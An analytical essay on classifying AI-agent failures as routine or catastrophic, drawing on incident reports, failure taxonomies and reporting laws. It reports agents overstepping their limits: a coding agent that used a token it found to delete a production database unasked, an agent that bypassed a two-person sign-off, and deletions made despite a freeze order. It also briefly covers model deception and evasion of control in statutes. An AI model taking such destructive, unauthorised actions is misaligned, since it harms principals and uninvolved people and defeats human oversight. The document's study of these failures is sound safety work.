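# Catastrophic and Routine Failures by AI Agents: Where the Line Falls and Whether Harm Can Be Presumed

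## AI agents, their principals, and how their failures are classified

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files or making purchases, toward a goal someone has given it. For example, an agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft for a person to send. Most agents today consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and tools such as a command line, a web browser, a payment card or another company's online service. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The term comes from the law of agency, where a principal appoints someone else to act in their name.

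A failure is any departure from what the principal asked for or authorised, whether or not it does damage. An agent fails if it books the wrong train, or if it opens a folder its principal had put off limits, even if it changes nothing there. Severity is how bad a failure's consequences are, regardless of how often it happens or what caused it. When people deliberately misuse agents for fraud or for breaking into computers, the principal is at fault, because the agent is doing what its principal wants.

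Most failures are routine, meaning that ordinary correction, averaging or compensation can deal with them. A few seem catastrophic, and people disagree about why. Some judge by the size of the harm, and others by whether it can be repaired. A third group judges by the kind of breach, so that deleting a database against orders is grave even if a backup turns up. Others think there is no line, only a scale of expected loss, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by its average severity. Courts have faced a similar problem, and they sometimes treat harm as established once someone proves a certain kind of wrong.

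### Three deletions from 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It lost its production database, the live data its customers work from, on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent involved was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which founder Jer Crane posted on X the next day, describes what happened. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for an API token (a string of characters that lets a program act on an account) and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything,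 it then sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database along with the volume's backups, which Railway kept inside the same volume.

The newest backup Crane could access was three months old. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of the bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

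Crane and Railway give different accounts of the token. Crane said he had created it to add and remove web domains, and that the setup process did not warn him it could also delete volumes. He complained that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so each one gives full control. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or one environment within a project, but that PocketOS's token had account-wide scope, the broadest available. He also conceded that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work needed.

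Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts conflict less than they seem to. Crane was wrong that Railway offered no narrower scope, but the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works rather than what it can do. He mentions fine-grained permissions only for a separate login route meant for third-party apps. His list doesn't include a token that works only for domains, which is what Crane thought he was creating. A token confined to staging would presumably have stopped this deletion, but one confined to the production project probably would not have.

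The two sides disagreed about recovery for only a few days. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes his update of 27 April, which said Railway's chief executive had messaged him that the company had recovered it. Abdelwahab states that the customer has all its data again. He explains that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not a customer sets up its own, and that the old deletion route had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the interface. By 30 April, Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reported that Crane and Railway agreed the data had been restored. Anyone who read only the first post would classify the PocketOS incident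 as a permanent loss of three months of business records, but the later posts describe a severe disruption over one weekend.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it produced a "confession" listing the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless the user explicitly requests them. This is weaker evidence than the on-the-record admission Crane takes it to be, because a language model asked to explain an action will write a plausible explanation that may not describe the process that led to the action. The list does help establish what the agent's instructions contained, and Crane says the rules match both Cursor's documented language and his own project's settings.

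It is disputed whether an AI agent did anything at all in the case of *The Challenge Sverige*, the Swedish edition of an American reality competition. On 14 October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet cited unnamed sources who said that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server holding the season's finished edit, and that the agent had erased the whole project beyond recovery. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, summarised the report that day and put the loss at many hundreds of days of work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* noted that there are no reports of what the agent was supposed to be doing on the server.

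The broadcaster, TV4, changed its account during the day, according to The Insider's Russian-language report, *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4 first confirmed a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about AI, while Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. Later the programme director, Mia Lindqvist, denied that an AI agent had acted on its own, said that most production companies now use AI, and named a failed backup at Mastiff as the main problem. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had traced the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff and not to AI. Digital Trends reported that Lindqvist had stopped short of ruling AI out, which is more consistent with her earlier statement than with the investigation's finding. Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026)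 reported TV4's denial without that reservation.

Neither the anonymous sources nor TV4, which has kept the details of its inquiry private, provides strong evidence of the cause. "Human error" might include a person giving an agent access it should never have had, though TV4's flat "not AI" seems to rule that out. The consequences are much clearer. The raw footage survived but the edit did not, so editors have to cut the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to some time in 2027. The case can illustrate the consequences of losing a finished edit, but it can't be used as evidence of what agents do.

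William Baude, a professor at the University of Chicago Law School, suffered less harm. He asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of constitutional-law lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reproduces the message he found when he returned. The agent reported that it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for autumn 2026 and a year of class notes, and had not restored them. It asked whether he could fetch them from Dropbox or whether it should try again through the browser. He recovered every file through Dropbox's version history, according to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*. *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, dates his post about the incident to 6 November.

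Nobody contests these facts, though they all come from Baude's own posts and screenshot. The Bengali daily Prothom Alo reported that he later said he had not told the agent to reorganise any files. Neither the version of Claude nor the cause of the deletion is public. According to the message NDTV quotes, the agent had found one wrong page reference, 485 instead of 484, and had not edited the notes. It therefore also left the page-number work undone, which is a second and very routine failure.

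### Sorting by cause, by breakdown and by consequence

The PocketOS failure can be classified by its cause, by what broke down, or by its consequence. The cause could be given as the agent's wrong assumption that a deletion would affect only staging, or as the overly powerful token that Railway's setup process issued. The breakdown was that an irreversible-looking command ran without any check. The consequence was lost reservations and stranded car renters. These descriptions are all true, but they place the case in different categories.

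Existing taxonomies classify failures by different criteria. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys many of them. Researchers on human–robot interaction have classified breakdowns by their origin, by whether they are technical or interactional, or by their effect on a person's trust. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, locates agent failures in planning, tool selection and execution. Microsoft's AI red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, groups failure modes by their impact on safe operation, drawing more on threats it anticipates than on failures it has observed. The team behind AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, reviewed more than 1,500 of its entries and identified nine types of harm. Whether failures appear to be getting worse could depend on which taxonomy is used.

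*AgentDoG* (2026), a framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory for monitoring agents, starts from an objection to flat lists that treat "prompt injection" and "unauthorised access" as two kinds of risk. Prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent reads, is a cause of trouble, while unauthorised access is something that can result. A single incident can involve both, so whoever labels it from such a list has to pick one or count the incident twice.

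Their remedy is to describe every incident three times over, on separate dimensions:

- **Risk source**, or where the trouble comes from. There are four classes: the user's input, what the agent observes in its environment, outside tools and services, and the agent's own internal errors.
- **Failure mode**, or how the trouble shows in what the agent does. Six modes concern behaviour, among them unconfirmed or over-privileged action, flawed planning, improper tool use and wasteful execution. Five more concern output, such as inaccurate information or the disclosure of private data.
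- **Real-world harm**, or what damage follows. The ten categories run from privacy, financial and physical harm to a residual one, "functional and opportunity harm", for work that simply goes wrong.

Separating behaviour from consequences is useful but harder to do consistently than it looks. The paper's introduction gives unauthorised access as an example of a consequence, but about a page later the paper gives it as an example of how a risk manifests in behaviour. Both descriptions are natural, since entering a system without permission is an act by the agent and also an injury to the system's owner. The inconsistency matters for drawing a severity line, because anyone who holds that the kind of breach makes a failure grave is using a classification of behaviour to settle a question about consequences.

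The harm dimension doesn't measure severity either. Its categories describe kinds of damage, not amounts, so "financial and economic harm" covers both an unwanted grocery order and a bankruptcy. Under *AgentDoG*'s definitions, Baude's deletion and the one at PocketOS would both plausibly be classified as an internal error that led to an unconfirmed action and caused functional harm. PocketOS might also get a financial label. A reader couldn't learn from these labels that Baude lost an afternoon at most, while PocketOS's customers faced a queue of people with no cars.

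### Twelve ways the interaction breaks down

In a study published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues classified what goes wrong between an agent and the people who use or encounter it. They drew on two public repositories, AIAAIC, with 2,249 records, and the AI Incident Database, with 1,505. The repositories overlap little. Of the 20 AIAAIC records and 16 AI Incident Database records with "agent" in the title, only six incidents appeared in both.

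The search covered 98 agent products by name, all records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". It returned 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. After a reading of the news reports behind each record, 255 were excluded: 135 did not involve an agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 concerned something other than an interaction, such as a dispute over training data. The remaining 695 incidents form the corpus. A check of 280 records, drawn at random from the 2,775 the search had passed over, found 23 that belonged in the corpus. If that rate holds for all 2,775, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the total. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which offers some reassurance that the other missed incidents would not require new ones.

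Two of the researchers developed the categories by writing short descriptions of what had broken down in 200 incidents, grouping the descriptions, and revising the groups through more than sixteen rounds. They then coded 139 incidents independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the failure modes and was 0.95 for the level of autonomy. These scores are good, but the two coders had worked out the definitions together, and a newcomer using the same codebook might well do worse.

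Each incident was classified by stage (during the interaction, when something has gone wrong, or over time) and by the agent's level of autonomy. At low autonomy, the user takes part in each contribution the agent makes, while at high autonomy the agent leads and the user delegates, approves or watches. There were 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy incidents. An incident can show more than one failure mode, so the counts below add up to more than 695.

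| Stage | Failure mode | What breaks down | Incidents | Low / high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People do not know that they face an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 88 | 63 / 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 184 / 40 |
| | Limited visibility | Users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 / 19 |
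| | Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 / 36 |
| | Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 170 / 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later steps or other people | 152 | 114 / 38 |
| | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 / 54 |
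| | Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a human does not work | 42 | 25 / 17 |
| | No effective repair | Affected people cannot undo the action or get a remedy | 42 | 22 / 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent's behaviour moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 43 / 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 16 / 28 |
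| | Unhealthy dependency | People come to lean on the agent for support or judgment | 54 | 49 / 5 |

In the row for "no timely intervention", 54 of 60 incidents come from the high band. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from differences in the counts, because repositories collect what journalists and volunteers choose to report. Their definition of failure also requires negative consequences. The corpus therefore excludes cases where an agent ignored an explicit order but did no damage, and it cannot be used to estimate how often that happens.

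They conclude that what a user can know, see, stop and undo depends on how people deploy an agent, not only on the underlying model. All twelve modes appeared in both the low-autonomy and high-autonomy bands, but in different forms. At low autonomy, "no effective repair" usually meant a false statement that kept coming back, as when Microsoft's Copilot resumed defaming a German journalist after three days. At high autonomy, it meant an action, as when Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear one project's cache, wiped an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

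The mechanism they propose is the interval between one point at which the user is involved and the next. When that interval is longer, an error that a person would have caught on reading becomes a change to files or to somebody else's affairs before anyone looks. A few familiar safeguards then protect less than people expect. An approval step works only if the agent cannot bypass it. In December 2025 Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Safety tests on the model miss cases in which the agent misreads an ordinary request and no attack is involved. On their account, a prohibition in the instructions is one request that the agent weighs against others; Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025 during an explicit freeze. The person harmed often has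 no connection to the agent. One agent testing a booking system removed a stranger from a waitlist and could not put them back.

The study is limited as evidence for the claim about deployment because the researchers compared incidents that differed in model, task and setting all at once. They did not run one model on one task under several settings, so their statement that the same model fails differently under different configurations is an inference from cases. The PocketOS case is closer to a controlled comparison. Abdelwahab writes that, at the time of the deletion, anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it, while a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since given the interface the same 48 hours, so the same command from the same agent would now leave two days for someone to notice, even with no improvement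 to the model.

### Failure mode and severity

None of this separates grave failures from routine ones, because Wang and colleagues put both under the same headings. "No timely intervention" covers the PocketOS incident and an Apple notification that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final was played. "Insufficient control" covers the Replit deletion and a smart speaker in Germany that played music at full volume at two in the morning until police came in and unplugged it. Behavioural drift includes a chatbot that called users by first names they had never given it and a vending business that an agent ruined over three weeks.

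Severity varies most within a failure mode when people's lives are involved. An AI program answered questions on Reddit for about a week while readers took it for a person. This is classified as an unclear agent role, and so is a case in which a chatbot persona assured a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real. He died on the way to an address it had given him. Another death is classified under dependency, which belongs to a different stage. The driver who died had come to rely on his Tesla's Autopilot and had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the last 37 minutes in which it was engaged. One mode can include both trivial failures and deaths, and deaths occur under more than one mode, so a failure's mode is a poor guide to its severity.

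The definition of "no effective repair" mentions a consequence, that nobody can undo the action, but the category still doesn't separate grave failures from minor ones. It includes both the wiped drive and the lost place on the waitlist, because harm can be permanent without being large.

The study lacks the data to rank the modes by average severity, which might otherwise rescue the taxonomy. Its coding sheets include the reported consequences of each incident, but the study coded and counted only stage, mode and autonomy. The repositories also probably under-record mild failures, since a small error that someone fixes in a minute rarely makes the news, so any average taken from them would overstate severity.

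Severity also keeps changing after the failure mode is settled. Wang and colleagues describe the PocketOS deletion without mentioning that Railway recovered the data, and they list backups deleted alongside a database among the things that make reversal impossible. The AI Incident Database's summary does mention the recovery. The recovery doesn't affect Wang and colleagues' classification, because the window for stopping the agent was nine seconds either way. But the severity of the failure depends almost entirely on it. The data was recovered from off-site copies, which Crane did not know he could count on when he rebuilt his customers' bookings by hand that Saturday.

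## The view that the size of the harm draws the line

If the way an agent failed is a poor guide to how bad the failure was, the obvious alternative is to measure the harm. On this view, a failure is catastrophic if its harm exceeds a stated size and routine otherwise, whatever the agent did and whether or not anyone could undo the harm. Lawmakers have mostly taken this approach. California, New York and Illinois have written figures into statute. The European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that drafts shared policy standards, list kinds of harm, most of which they qualify with the word "serious".

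The first argument for a numerical threshold is that everyone can know it in advance. A developer whose agent has just done damage has reason to prefer a definition that excludes it, and a regulator under political pressure may prefer one that includes it. If the number is already published, neither can choose the definition to suit the case. This matters more when a fine depends on the definition. In California, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

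Harm is also easier to establish than cause. Outsiders still can't tell whether an agent erased *The Challenge Sverige*, but both sides of that dispute accept that the edit is gone. Nobody can be sure why the PocketOS agent deleted a volume, but the car-rental businesses could count their missing bookings. Someone who classifies failures by size works from invoices, medical records and death certificates, and others can use the same records to check the classification.

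Someone also has to read the reports. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review every incident report that a developer submits. The two public repositories that Wang and colleagues searched contain about 3,750 records in total, and those cover only the incidents that somebody thought worth writing up. If developers had to report every misbooked train and overwritten file, the office would need a large staff just to find the few reports that called for urgent action.

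### What the laws count

SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage or losses. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The harm must arise from a single incident, so small losses from many separate failures are not added together.

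The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The act requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The figures matter for two of them, because both refer to catastrophic risk. One is harm that results when such a risk materialises. The other is a model's deception of its developer, which can be reportable even if it hurts nobody, provided that it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The figures do not affect the remaining two. Loss of control of a model and unauthorised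 access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are each reportable if they cause even one death or bodily injury. California's legislators evidently did not think that size alone would identify every incident they wanted reported.

A large enough number of victims does not guarantee a report either. Suppose a hospital's agent misreads an instruction, changes the doses of sixty patients and kills them. The deaths exceed the threshold of 50, but an honest mistake is not murder, and an agent that misunderstood its orders has not obviously evaded anyone's control. The act defines neither "evading the control" nor "loss of control", so the developer could at least argue that it need not report the deaths. For ordinary blunders by an agent working for its principal, which make up most failures, the duty to report could depend more on the wording of the list than on the number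 of victims.

New York and Illinois have adopted California's definition. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, repeats California's figures and its list of three kinds of conduct. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm DWT. The reporting rules differ mainly in their deadlines. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, while New York will give them 72 hours from determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets 72 hours from reasonable belief, and it enters into force on 1 January 2027,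 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The figure of 50 came out of the legislative process, and these texts give no calculation for it. An early California Assembly committee analysis describes a bill with a threshold of more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gives more than 50. New York's first version also used 100, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The dollar figure stayed at $1 billion throughout. If the two limits are meant to mark equally bad events, one victim was equivalent to about $10 million of property damage under the early California bill and about $20 million under the final act, though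 nobody seems to have argued for either rate.

A defender of thresholds can reply that speed limits and voting ages are also arbitrary at the margin, and that they work because everyone knows them. The way the two limits combine is harder to defend. They are alternatives and are not added together, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would exceed neither. The figures are also likely to stay as they are for some time. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the act covers, but not to the definition of "catastrophic risk."

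The European and OECD definitions avoid these oddities because they contain no figures. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the EU's AI Act, gives the wording of Article 3(49), which defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: a death or serious harm to someone's health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. Size is only part of this definition, because the disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious, and the rights clause has no size requirement, so on its face a trivial infringement would count.

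The AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed the rules for these systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products that EU safety law already regulates. Few incidents will fall under the reporting duty for high-risk systems before those dates. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the European Commission's AI Office will also receive some of the reports directly, under its new powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

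The OECD's draft definitions are not binding. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) drew on more than 30 existing frameworks to propose four levels, in ascending order. An AI hazard could plausibly lead to harm, and an AI incident does lead to harm. A serious incident causes a death or serious harm of one of the listed kinds, which nearly match the EU's, except that a violation of rights must also be serious. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. Perset and Aranda count financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. They leave each jurisdiction to decide how much harm is serious, which they call "highly context-dependent".

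The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is at least a hundred times California's dollar figure. OpenAI uses the definition to choose which model capabilities to track and guard against, not to classify incidents that have already happened.

| Text | What it counts | Figure | Duty it triggers |
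|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Deaths and serious injuries, or property loss, in a single incident of three listed kinds | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Developer reports to the state within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | The same | The same | Developer reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same | The same | Developer reports within 72 hours |
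| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Death or harm to health, disruption of infrastructure, infringement of rights, harm to property or the environment | None | Provider reports to the authorities; high-risk rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| OECD serious incident | Nearly the same as the EU, plus harm to communities | None | None |
| OpenAI severe harm (April 2025) | Deaths and grave injuries, or economic damage | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI tracks the capability and applies safeguards |

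### The three deletions under these definitions

None of the three deletions came close to a numerical threshold for harm. When the PocketOS agent deleted the database in April 2026, nobody was hurt, and the harm from a weekend of disruption to a small company and its customers was far below $1 billion. Only California's law was in force at the time, and any duty to report would have belonged to Anthropic, as the developer of the model, assuming that Claude Opus 4.6 passed the computing threshold. DWT notes that New York's law, which borrows its categories from California's, does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them.

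It is unclear how much of PocketOS's loss would count towards the total. SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property" and defines property to include intangible property, so business records plausibly qualify. A Saturday Crane spent rebuilding bookings, or a rental a customer lost at the counter, looks more like lost time and income. The early draft in the California Assembly's first analysis referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which might have reached further.

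The Swedish case doesn't qualify if TV4 is right that no AI was involved. If the anonymous sources are right instead, the finished edit is intangible property, and Örn's report put the work at many hundreds of days. A thousand days at a generous $2,000 a day would be $2 million, one five-hundredth of the $1 billion threshold. Postponing the premiere will have cost more, but that cost would have to be several hundred times the $2 million to reach the threshold. William Baude's lecture notes were recovered, so that loss is clearly below the threshold too.

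The classifications are less certain under the definitions without figures. PocketOS is an AI incident under the OECD's wording because financial harm to a firm is harm to property, and the Swedish loss would be one too if an agent caused it. Whether either was *serious* is debatable. Permanently losing a season's edit sounds serious for a production company, and losing three months of a firm's records sounded serious while people believed the loss was permanent. Baude's case is closer to the OECD's "near miss", an event that could have led to harm, which Perset and Aranda classify as a hazard.

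Even a finding of serious harm to property might not lead to a report in Europe. The fields that Cuatrecasas lists for stand-alone high-risk systems do not obviously include a coding assistant or an agent on a television company's server. These cases could therefore meet the EU's definition and still fall outside the duty on high-risk systems, because that duty also depends on what the system is for. The model-maker has a separate duty, but it would not settle the argument about what "serious" means.

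PocketOS also shows that a measurement of harm depends on when it is made. Railway's chief executive told Crane of the recovery on 27 April, three days after the deletion. A report filed under a 72-hour deadline might have described a permanent loss and gone out of date within hours, whereas a report filed on day 15 would have described a recovery. New York and California both let developers file amended reports, which corrects the record but doesn't help an official who has to decide on the second day how many people to assign.

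### A loss that ruins one firm

The main objection to these figures is that they are scaled to society as a whole, and most of an agent's principals are much smaller. An agent could wipe out a family business, its owner's savings and the jobs of its ten employees without the loss appearing in any of the three states' reports. From the family's point of view, at least, it seems wrong to call that a routine failure.

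One remedy is to measure the loss, *L*, as a share of the principal's assets before the loss, *A*. A loss crosses an absolute threshold if *L* exceeds a fixed sum, here $1 billion, and a relative threshold if *L*/*A* exceeds a fixed share, say 25%. The following principals are invented.

| Principal | Assets (*A*) | Loss (*L*) | *L*/*A* | Over $1 billion? | Over 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small software firm | $400,000 | $300,000 | 75% | No | Yes |
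| Global retailer | $200 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.6% | Yes | No |
| Student with a shopping agent | $200 | $150 | 75% | No | Yes |

The two tests give different results on every row. The retailer has lost as much as 4,000 of the small firms would lose together, but it will pay its staff next month and the small firm may not. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that extra money is worth less to its owner as the owner's wealth rises. On his formula, the burden of losing *L* from wealth of *A* is ln(*A*/(*A* − *L*)). This is about 1.39 for the small firm and 0.006 for the retailer, so the small firm's burden is about 230 times as great. The burden grows without limit as *L* approaches *A*, the point at which the owner is ruined.

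A relative test overstates the student's loss. An unwanted $150 purchase takes the same share of the student's money as the deletion took of the firm's, so the formula gives it the same 1.39, even though a refund or a week of shifts would recover the money. The test can also understate the losses of a very large company. The retailer could lose $49 billion without reaching 25% of its assets, and few people would call that routine.

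A mixed rule can fix both faults. It might count a failure as grave if the loss exceeds $1 billion, or if it exceeds both $50,000 and 25% of the principal's assets. The failures that hit the firm and the retailer would then count as grave, and the student's would not. But this rule has three thresholds to dispute instead of one, and someone has to find out what the principal owns. Private companies don't generally publish this, and a small software firm's accounts may be a poor guide to its real position, since most of its value lies in customers who could leave. A developer like Anthropic, which has to decide whether to report the failure, would know very little about those accounts.

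The principal's assets may also be the wrong ones to measure. At PocketOS, part of the harm fell on car-rental businesses that had never dealt with the agent and on renters whose bookings were missing. The loss as a share of PocketOS's assets doesn't measure how badly any of them fared. To treat them consistently, the rule would need a separate calculation for everyone who lost something, and it would no longer be the simple public line that made thresholds attractive.

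The OECD's top category, disaster, is already relative. Perset and Aranda define it by a community's ability to cope using its own resources, so a failure that a large city would absorb could be a disaster for a village. Applied to a single firm, the test would be whether the firm could get through the loss without outside help. Crane could rebuild some bookings unaided, but its full recovery depended on Railway. That dependence shows how much danger the company was in better than any percentage of its balance sheet, though such a test would be very hard to write into a reporting deadline.

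### Public reporting and private risk

Defenders of absolute figures can fairly reply that the objection confuses two decisions. A state has to decide which events justify an official's time, so it needs a line that means the same thing for every developer. It can reasonably care about total harm and leave a single firm's losses to contracts, insurance and the courts. A firm's owner has to decide what could put the firm out of business, and because the owner should know the accounts, he or she can set a relative line without asking anyone. A firm with $400,000 might decide that no agent working unattended may hold a credential that exposes more than $20,000 of its assets. That rule would have kept an account-wide token like PocketOS's out of the agent's reach.

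This answers the complaint that a $1 billion threshold is insulting to victims of smaller losses. The threshold determines only whether the state requires a report, not how bad the loss was for those who suffered it. But it also means the statutory figure cannot define "catastrophic". The same deletion can be routine for California and catastrophic for the company that lost its data, because the two judgments serve different people.

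The reply is weaker on information. To manage the risk privately, a firm needs to know how often agents of a given kind delete databases or misuse credentials. It can't learn this from its own experience, since the first such event might put it out of business. Reports under the state laws won't fill the gap, because they cover almost none of these events and are kept confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and provides only for anonymised, aggregated summaries from January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The confidentiality also somewhat weakens the claim that thresholds are checkable. Outsiders can check whether 51 people died, but they would struggle to find out whether a developer had reported a deception that hurt nobody.

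It would be better to set a lower line for reporting failures and a higher one for investigating them. The OECD's scale could accommodate this, since its lowest level includes near misses, and aviation has long sorted failures into several severity classes instead of two. A developer could report a deleted database on a short standard form, which an official would count but not necessarily read, while a death would lead to an inquiry.

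*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would expand safety incident reporting and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. These two measures call for different thresholds. A high threshold makes sense for a shutdown, which affects everyone who relies on the model. If the legislature also wants incident reports to help firms the size of PocketOS, the state will have to collect reports of much smaller losses and publish more than an annual summary.

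## The view that irreparable harm draws the line

Some researchers call a failure catastrophic if it causes irreparable harm, meaning damage that later good performance, restoration or payment cannot make up for. They call any other failure routine. They think that whether the harm can be repaired matters more than its size in money. For example, a firm that loses $300,000 to its agent may be able to earn the money back in a year, but if it loses the only copy of its customer records, it can't get them back by working harder, even if an accountant values that loss at $300,000 too.

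The argument starts from the premise that people ordinarily cope with an unreliable system by averaging out its errors and learning from them. If an agent goes wrong once in every 10,000 tasks and each error costs $20 to put right, the errors cost an average of a fifth of a cent per task, which the principal can treat as a running expense. If each error kills someone, the low average doesn't help the person who dies, and the agent has about a 63% chance of killing at least one person in its first 10,000 tasks. To reduce that chance to 1%, its developers would have to cut the error rate to about one in a million. They also can't wait for an error to reveal the fault, because they need to prevent even the first one.

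The AI researcher Daniel Ziegler applies this reasoning to much more capable systems in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He argues that a very intelligent system with almost any influence on the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions, so developers need to train it to get things right every time, or very close to it.

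### Episodes that must not happen even once

In his 2016 essay *Learning with catastrophes* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people will not accept it even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The essay turns this definition into a learning problem.

An agent works through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an "oracle" can examine any transcript, real or invented, and label it catastrophic or acceptable. For a weak system, the oracle could be a quality-assurance analyst. A powerful system might do harmful things that look harmless to a person, so Christiano wants its oracle to be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the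 agent. Once deployed, the agent has no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript means the whole attempt has failed.

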